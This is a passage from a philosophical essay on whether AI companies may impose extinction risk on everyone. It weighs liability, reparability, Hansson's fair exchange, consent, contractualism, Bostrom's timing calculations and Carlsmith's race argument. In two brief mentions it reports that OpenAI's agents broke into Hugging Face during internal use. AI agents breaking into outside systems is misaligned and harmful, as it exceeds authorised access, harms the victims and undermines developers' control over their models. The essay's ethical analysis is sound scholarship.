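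After an extinction, nobody would be left to claim or pay compensation, so the Natural Lottery Rule would cost a developer nothing. The remaining option is to pay people directly for bearing the risk. If ten dollars is a fair price for bearing a one in a million risk of death, paying all 8 billion people would cost $80 billion. If the price is proportional to the risk, a one in a billion risk would cost a cent per person, or $80 million in total, which a large AI company could afford. A 10% risk would cost a million dollars per person, or $8 quadrillion in total, which is dozens of times what the world produces in a year. Many people would refuse to accept the risk at that price. The developer would also have to know the probability, which the Natural Lottery Rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

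### What liability can cover

Liability makes more sense for harms after which someone can still sue and someone can still pay. A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, from the members of Congress Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, to help outsiders sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

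Such rules would help with responsibility gaps, which Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) describe in *Ethical risk for AI* as cases where it seems right to hold someone responsible for an AI system's output, but it is unclear whom. Developers can choose the training data without being able to predict what the model will do. A liability rule can require the developer to pay even when nobody at the company foresaw or wanted what happened.

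Liability could cover a harm like the break-in at Hugging Face, since the victim is a company that still exists and OpenAI has the money to pay. But no developer could pay for a pandemic that killed a million people. At ten million dollars per death, the same rate as ten dollars for a one in a million risk, the bill would be $10 trillion. Once the damage exceeds everything a company owns, making it worse costs the company nothing more, so fear of lawsuits is weakest as a deterrent against the greatest harms.

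The draft SAFE AI Act combines liability with regulation. Hashim and colleagues note that, like the two other main bills on advanced AI, it would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Blocking a model beforehand makes more sense than relying on liability if nobody could pay for the harm afterwards.

### Harms that nobody could repair

In *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* (2018), Hayenhjelm also explores two versions of a principle that starts from this limit. On the first, it is wrong to impose a risk of harm that is irreparable in principle because a whole kind of thing would be permanently lost. On the second, it is wrong to impose a risk of harm that could be repaired in principle, though not compensated, if the damage would exceed what anyone could realistically repair.

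Human extinction falls under the first version. Driving apparently doesn't, because a fatal accident destroys a person but not a kind of thing, although relying on this distinction is a little uncomfortable because the victim dies in either case. The principle therefore singles out extinction without adding up 8 billion individual claims, the step that caused trouble for a sliding threshold.

Hayenhjelm wants a principle that would rule out large catastrophes without halting desirable progress. But if the principle ruled out every act with any chance of causing an irreparable loss, it would forbid crossing the street, since, as Häggström points out, almost anything might set off a global catastrophe. Hayenhjelm is concerned with risky policy decisions, so the principle may not apply to crossing the street. But governments and companies also make many decisions that have some tiny chance of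 wiping out a species or starting a war.

Refusing to build AI might also carry a risk of irreparable loss, if AI could have prevented a worse pandemic. The principle would then seem to forbid both options. A defender of the principle could distinguish imposing a risk from failing to remove one, or could ignore risks below some probability. The second reply brings back a threshold, though perhaps a more defensible one, because it would apply only to irreparable losses.

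### Hansson's fair exchange of risks

Hansson also keeps the right against all risk, which Hansson's lecture slides *Seven Myths of Risk* call a prima facie right. Hansson holds that this right gives way when the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed, not just people on average.

Suppose, for example, that a town has 10,000 drivers, and that in a year each of them exposes B to a one in a billion chance of death. B's total risk is about one in 100,000. In return, B may drive and expose the others to the same small risk. If being able to get around is worth more to B than avoiding this total risk, and the same is true of the others, everyone gains from the exchange.

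B gains nothing from A's Sunday drive itself but does gain from a system in which people may drive for pleasure. Hansson's condition applies to the whole system, so it permits the drive. It also permits making toast, for the same reason. It doesn't permit Russian roulette with a sleeping person, however many chambers the revolver has, because B gains nothing from a practice of people pointing guns at sleepers. The condition therefore separates toast from roulette without relying on a risk threshold or on A's intentions.

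People who never drive, such as a blind resident, may still gain from buses, ambulances and deliveries. But if someone gets almost nothing from traffic and lives beside the busiest road, the system is not yet equitable. The town could lower the speed limit there or give that person something else of value. It would not have to ban cars, so Hansson's condition is less likely to cause paralysis than a rule that each individual act must benefit everyone it endangers.

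The condition is harder to apply once we ask what the system includes. If we count only traffic, a few people who gain nothing from it could block all driving. If we count everything society does, almost everybody benefits, but the owners of a polluting factory could cite the benefits of hospitals to justify the pollution. A reasonable middle course is to count only benefits that depend on people being free to impose roughly the kind of risk in question. The owners could then cite the goods and jobs that factories provide, but not the benefits of hospitals.

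### Is AI development a fair exchange?

Hansson distinguishes three roles people can have in relation to a risk: being exposed to it, benefiting from it, and making decisions about it. One person can have more than one. Drivers usually have the first two, and as voters they also have some influence over speed limits and vehicle standards.

Douglas and colleagues apply these roles to AI. People exposed to a risk but with no say in it depend on those who decide, which puts them in danger of domination. In republican political theory, this means roughly being subject to someone else's power to decide, even if that person is kind. Their examples are self-driving taxis and attachments for surgical robots, but the roles also apply to the risk of human extinction.

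The people who build advanced AI share its risk, since they would die along with everyone else if it caused extinction, but they don't exchange risks with the people they endanger. A farmer in Malawi does nothing that exposes an AI researcher in San Francisco to a comparable danger, and gets no permission to do so in return. Drivers expose one another to risks of similar size, whereas a few companies expose 8 billion people to a risk that almost none of those people could impose.

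More people benefit from AI than take part in decisions about developing it. Its users benefit, and many people who never use it may benefit from research done with it. Still, the companies' owners and employees stand to gain far more money than anyone else, though everyone bears the risk of death.

The companies also make most of the decisions. Douglas and colleagues argue that dependence need not become domination if decision-makers meet their responsibilities to the people they affect. That protection is weak if only the decision-makers check whether they have done so. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. But an auditor can criticise a decision without being able to stop it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model,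 though the approval would come from the US government, and only about 4% of the people at risk live in the United States.

### If the benefits reached everyone

A developer's best reply is that AI could bring cures and wealth to everyone, including the farmer in Malawi. If so, it would not matter much that the farmer imposes no risk in return. People who never drive ambulances accept the risks from them because they may need one. Hansson requires that the system be equitable and work to each person's advantage, and a one-sided risk with widely shared benefits could in principle meet that condition.

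How large the benefits must be depends on the risk and on who bears it. Take someone who would otherwise live another 60 years. A 10% risk of dying now costs that person six years on average. Since only survivors enjoy the benefits, AI would have to add almost seven years to the person's life just to break even. A patient with five years left would break even with about seven extra months, so the same gamble could be good for the patient and bad for the patient's grandchildren. If the risk were one in a million, half an hour of extra life would be enough for the younger person. (These sums leave out wealth and comfort on one side, and on the other the deaths of everyone the person cares about.)

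Fast AI development should be compared with slower, safer development as well as with a world that never gets AI. Suppose that developers could deliver the same cures ten years later at a hundredth of the risk. The faster route might still leave most people better off than having no AI, but it would expose them to a danger that the slower route would largely avoid. Drivers can't defend speeding through a town by pointing out that the residents are better off with cars than without them. Some people would die waiting for the later cures, but a developer who defends the faster route on that ground needs to say how many and compare that number with the risk.

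The benefits would also have to reach people who can't pay for them. If each person's right gives way only when that person gains, a company can't just predict that prices will fall or that governments will share the wealth. The farmer would need a claim to the medicine or the money, granted before the company takes the risk and enforceable by someone outside the company. Enforcing it might be difficult against a company that controlled superintelligence.

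If such a claim were in place, and the risk were low enough that the benefits outweighed it for each person, a developer could make a serious case on Hansson's terms. The farmer might still refuse the bargain. Hansson's condition, as stated, requires that the system be fair and work to the farmer's advantage, but it leaves open whether others may accept the bargain on the farmer's behalf.

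## Consent and justification to each person

The farmer could settle the question by personally agreeing to the bargain, which would waive the right. Consent works well where each person can accept or decline separately, as patients do before an operation, but an AI developer can't expose only willing people to a risk of extinction. Häggström applies a dilemma from Hansson to AI. If every person may refuse, one refusal stops any project that affects many people, and paralysis returns. If one refusal isn't enough to stop a project, Hansson thinks we shouldn't call the process informed consent, because individuals have lost the right to opt out. Häggström considers geoengineering (deliberate large-scale interference with the climate) perhaps the closest parallel, since it too could affect virtually everyone.

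Developers can't infer consent from the popularity of their products either. A person who stops using chatbots faces the same risk of extinction as before, so using them doesn't show that the person accepts the risk. Consent also has to be informed. A surgeon can tell a patient how often an operation of that kind kills people, but nobody knows the odds of an AI catastrophe.

### Can a majority accept the risk for everyone?

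Häggström wants democratic consent, through elections in which the risk from AI is a central issue and voters know enough to judge it. Writing in August 2025, he saw neither condition met. He doesn't ask for unanimity, which would have stopped much of the technological progress that made people richer. In *Full speed ahead!*, he later put the minimum at a solid majority of the world's population.

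A majority vote doesn't waive the rights of the people who lose it. If two of the three passengers in Häggström's taxi want to jump the bridge and the third refuses, the driver still may not jump. We accept majority votes on speed limits because a town needs some rule about speed, the losers share most of the benefits, and they can try to change the limit at the next election, whereas an extinction can't be reversed.

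The best argument for voting is that either choice leaves some people worse off. If the world stops building advanced AI, some patients it might have cured will die, and they may not have agreed to that. Some collective decision is therefore unavoidable, and a vote is fairer than leaving it to a few companies. But this argument doesn't justify going ahead on a bare majority, because the people who voted against could die from what the majority chose to do, whereas the patients would die of a disease.

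Nobody can currently hold a world referendum, so in practice national governments decide. The current example is the MONITOR Act, which Senator Schiff introduced on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January.

Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as a full licensing regime that would in effect make the Trump administration's current practice official. Independent organisations would verify the models. Approval before release may still come too late, because companies first run their models internally, as OpenAI was doing when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models also before internal use.

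The US government's approval of a model could count at most as consent by Americans, and even that is doubtful, since Hashim and colleagues mention a poll in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. A farmer in Malawi has no vote in the US, so the US government could not legitimately accept the risk on everyone's behalf. It could still legitimately block a model for everyone's sake. The farmer might miss a cure as a result, but has no right to have an American company develop one.

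### Justifying a risk without asking

On the best-known version of contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's, an act is permissible only if nobody could reasonably reject a principle that allows it. To apply this test, we compare the objections individuals could raise to allowing the act with those they could raise to forbidding it. We don't add different people's objections together, so a million mild headaches never outweigh one death. Contractualists don't require anyone's actual agreement.

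Suppose a million people live in a region where Sunday drives kill ten of them a year. Ex post contractualists judge the practice by how people end up. Each of the ten can object that the practice kills them, and nobody who had to give up Sunday drives would lose nearly as much. Ex post contractualism would therefore forbid the drives and a great many other ordinary activities, so it leads to paralysis even without appealing to a right against risk.

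Ex ante contractualists look at people's prospects beforehand. Nobody knows who the ten will be, so each person can object only to a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, which the pleasure of driving may outweigh. Frick (2015) defends this version in *Contractualism and social risk*. The aim, in the words of the subtitle, is to "count the numbers without aggregating". On this view, ten deaths are better than a hundred because each person then runs a tenth of the risk.

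In *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012), the philosopher Aaron James presents the choice between the versions as a dilemma. If contractualists allow ex post objections, they have trouble justifying the risks that most public policies create. If they consider only each person's prospects, it is unclear how their advice differs from that of cost-benefit analysis. For example, when everyone faces the same risk and the same benefit, whatever is best for each person in expectation is also best in total.

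Extinction raises a further difficulty for ex post contractualists. Sunday drives will almost certainly kill somebody, whereas a 10% risk of extinction will probably kill nobody but could kill everyone. If contractualists give a victim's objection its full strength however unlikely a victim is, they must forbid both, along with trivial risks like those from toast. If they instead discount the objection by the probability that there will be a victim, the objection to the drives keeps nearly its full strength, while the objection to risking extinction shrinks to a tenth. That can't be right, and contractualists can't appeal to the 8 billion potential victims to fix it, because they refuse to add objections together.

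Hayenhjelm and Wolff doubt that contractualism can handle new risks that fall on masses of people, and the case of superintelligence gives them some support. Its novelty is also a problem, because an ex ante contractualist has to ask whether superintelligence would improve each person's prospects when neither the risk nor the benefit is known.

### Bostrom's case for the gamble

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the strongest case that people alive today would gain. He mostly works with averages across the world's population, so his argument is not contractualist. But a developer who wanted to justify the risk to each person would need something like it.

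Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day already. An average person has about 40 years left. Suppose that superintelligence, if it goes well, keeps everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which is about 0.07%. People would then live another 1,400 years or so on average. If *x* is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it now increases life expectancy when

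(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

and this holds for any risk below about 97%. If success meant only 60 more years instead of 40, the limit would be 33%, which is still well above 10%.

Bostrom therefore rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several months, with a small but growing risk of death each day. The operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years of better health. The patient may do well to wait if a more skilful surgeon will soon be available.

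Most of the paper is about how long to wait. In Bostrom's basic model, people go on dying of other causes during a delay, while safety researchers reduce the risk of catastrophe. It follows from his formula for the best launch date that waiting is worthwhile when

*p*(*m* + *r*) > *m* − *m*₁

where *p* is the present risk of catastrophe, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, *m* is the present yearly death rate and *m*₁ is the death rate after success. Bostrom's 40 remaining years correspond to a death rate of 2.5% a year. If the risk is 10%, it then makes sense to wait only if safety work removes about a fifth of the risk each year.

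In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety work speeds up once a company has a system it could deploy, because researchers can study that system and use it in their work. Progress is fast for some weeks or months and then slows. For many settings, the best policy is to reach that point fast and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. The best length for the pause also depends on what safety tests reveal in the meantime.

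The basic model overstates the harm of waiting. It spreads deaths evenly over time, but most people alive today are young or middle-aged and won't die soon. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the population a year. At that death rate, waiting is worthwhile at a 10% risk if safety work removes about 6% of the risk each year, rather than the 20% the basic model requires.

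The 97% limit also depends on the assumption that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year. Discounting future years at 3% a year, Bostrom's medium rate, lowers the limit to about 44% for launching now instead of never. He also grants that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once. Allowing for this caution lengthens the best delays, though in his models it doesn't change the overall pattern of results.

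### Old people, young people and patients

A contractualist can't stop at the average person. Bostrom's sum gives different limits for people with different numbers of years left:

| Years left without superintelligence | Highest acceptable risk if success means 1,400 years | Highest acceptable risk if success adds 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.6% | 80% |
| 40 | 97% | 33% |
| 60 | 96% | 25% |

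All three people would gain from a gamble with a 10% risk if the only alternative were never to build superintelligence. They disagree more about when to build it. Suppose that launching now carries a 20% risk, and that five years of safety work would reduce the risk to about 7%. A healthy 20-year-old will almost certainly survive the wait, so the delay raises their chance of reaching the long life from 80% to about 93%. The same delay lowers the chance from 80% to about 47% for an 85-year-old who has an even chance of living five more years.

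If we compare individual people's objections, the 85-year-old's objection to waiting looks stronger than the 20-year-old's objection to hurrying. Bostrom also finds that giving extra weight to people who are badly off, including the old and the sick, favours an earlier launch. A contractualist can reply that the 85-year-old would die of old age, while the 20-year-old would die because of what the developer did. Most people think killing someone is harder to justify than failing to save someone else, and Bostrom's calculations leave out this difference.

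In ordinary surgery, the patient decides whether to have the operation, and it endangers nobody else. Suppose a surgeon operated on everyone in a hospital, including healthy visitors and patients who had refused, because the average patient would benefit. Good survival statistics would not justify this, because they leave out whether each person chose the operation.

The sum could even justify deliberate mass killing. Bostrom notes that the risk in his models can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. Suppose a developer could give 3% of humanity 1,400 years each by killing the other 97%. The average would be 42 years, two more than now, so the sum would justify the killing. If a lottery picked the survivors, an ex ante contractualist would have trouble objecting, because everyone's prospects would improve before the draw. Bostrom's actual case is less disturbing, since nobody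 benefits from anyone else's death in an extinction. But a higher average is clearly not enough to make killing permissible.

Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He considers only people who already exist and sets aside the moral status of digital minds. He also warns that a pause could backfire, for example by moving the work to less careful developers or by becoming permanent.

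Bostrom expects that people's stated preferences may differ from what is best for them on his models. They may disagree about how risky AI is, care about future generations, or misunderstand their own interests. An old person may want AI delayed for a grandchild's sake, but Bostrom thinks such concerns roughly cancel out, because young people also care about their parents and grandparents.

Häggström finds this attitude alarming. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He rejects going ahead anyway on the grounds that people are confused about what they really want, which he calls a kind of paternalism. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Although Bostrom limits his analysis to existing people, Häggström still holds him responsible for choosing to publish that part first.

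Häggström cites no survey for his guess, and people may well give unreliable answers to such an unfamiliar question. But if they misjudge their own interests, Bostrom can explain the calculation to them and ask again. A surgeon who thinks a patient's refusal is foolish may likewise argue with the patient, but may not operate without consent.

### Would someone else build it anyway?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the risk is unjustified at present, although he works for Anthropic, one of the companies taking it. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, published in November 2025, he explained why he was joining the company to help design Claude's character. He thinks the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future is in double digits, and that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

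Carlsmith doesn't believe the medical and economic benefits currently justify this risk. He thinks even an entirely selfish person would probably do better to wait at least a few years while researchers learn more about safety. He gives no calculation, but death rates support his view. An average person has less than a 1% chance of dying in a given year. If the risk is 10%, reducing it to 9% during a year's delay would be enough to justify waiting for that person, though perhaps not for the 85-year-old.

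He also thinks that no private company should have the power to impose such a risk on everyone alive. Ideally no single government would have it either, though he is less sure that this is feasible. This objection is about who has the power to decide, so it would hold even if Bostrom's calculations were right.

Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else might build it anyway. Samuel Marks gave a similar reason after Coxon resigned. Carlsmith doesn't conclude that Anthropic should shut down on its own now, but thinks a time may come when it should drop out of the race.

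This argument is about the risk a company adds, so it can succeed even if the total risk is intolerable. Suppose C is about to play Russian roulette on B with two bullets in a six-chamber revolver, but will go home if A first plays on B with one bullet. A's turn reduces B's risk from 1 in 3 to 1 in 6, and A could justify that to B. If C plays anyway, B's risk rises to 44%, and A could not justify the turn to B in that way.

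AI companies have so far looked more like the second case, because the others carry on when one releases a better model. A careful company could still reduce the total risk by sharing safety research, setting better standards or giving governments evidence of danger. Carlsmith thinks that these benefits outweigh Anthropic's contribution to the race, but he is less sure of this than he would like to be.

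Every competitor can use the same argument, and two companies that each consider the other more reckless can both conclude that they must get there first. Carlsmith considers the reply that Anthropic should stop, because that is the policy it wants everyone to follow. He answers that some competitors say they would go ahead whatever anyone else did. That is a good reason to doubt that a unilateral stop would work, but it doesn't excuse those competitors.

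The argument also no longer holds if governments can make everyone stop, which Carlsmith calls a clear solution in principle. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that in September lawmakers proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and technology executives urged the United Nations to act. A company can less easily insist that its rivals would never slow down when some of their leaders are asking for help to do so.

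These efforts haven't stopped anyone yet. The employees were asking for tools that still need developing, and an American ban would not by itself bind a developer in China. So a company may be right, for now, that others would continue without it. But if this is its only justification, it should support efforts to make everyone stop, as Carlsmith says Anthropic should be ready to do. If it lobbied against rules that would restrain its reckless rivals, it would be helping to preserve the situation it uses to justify continuing.
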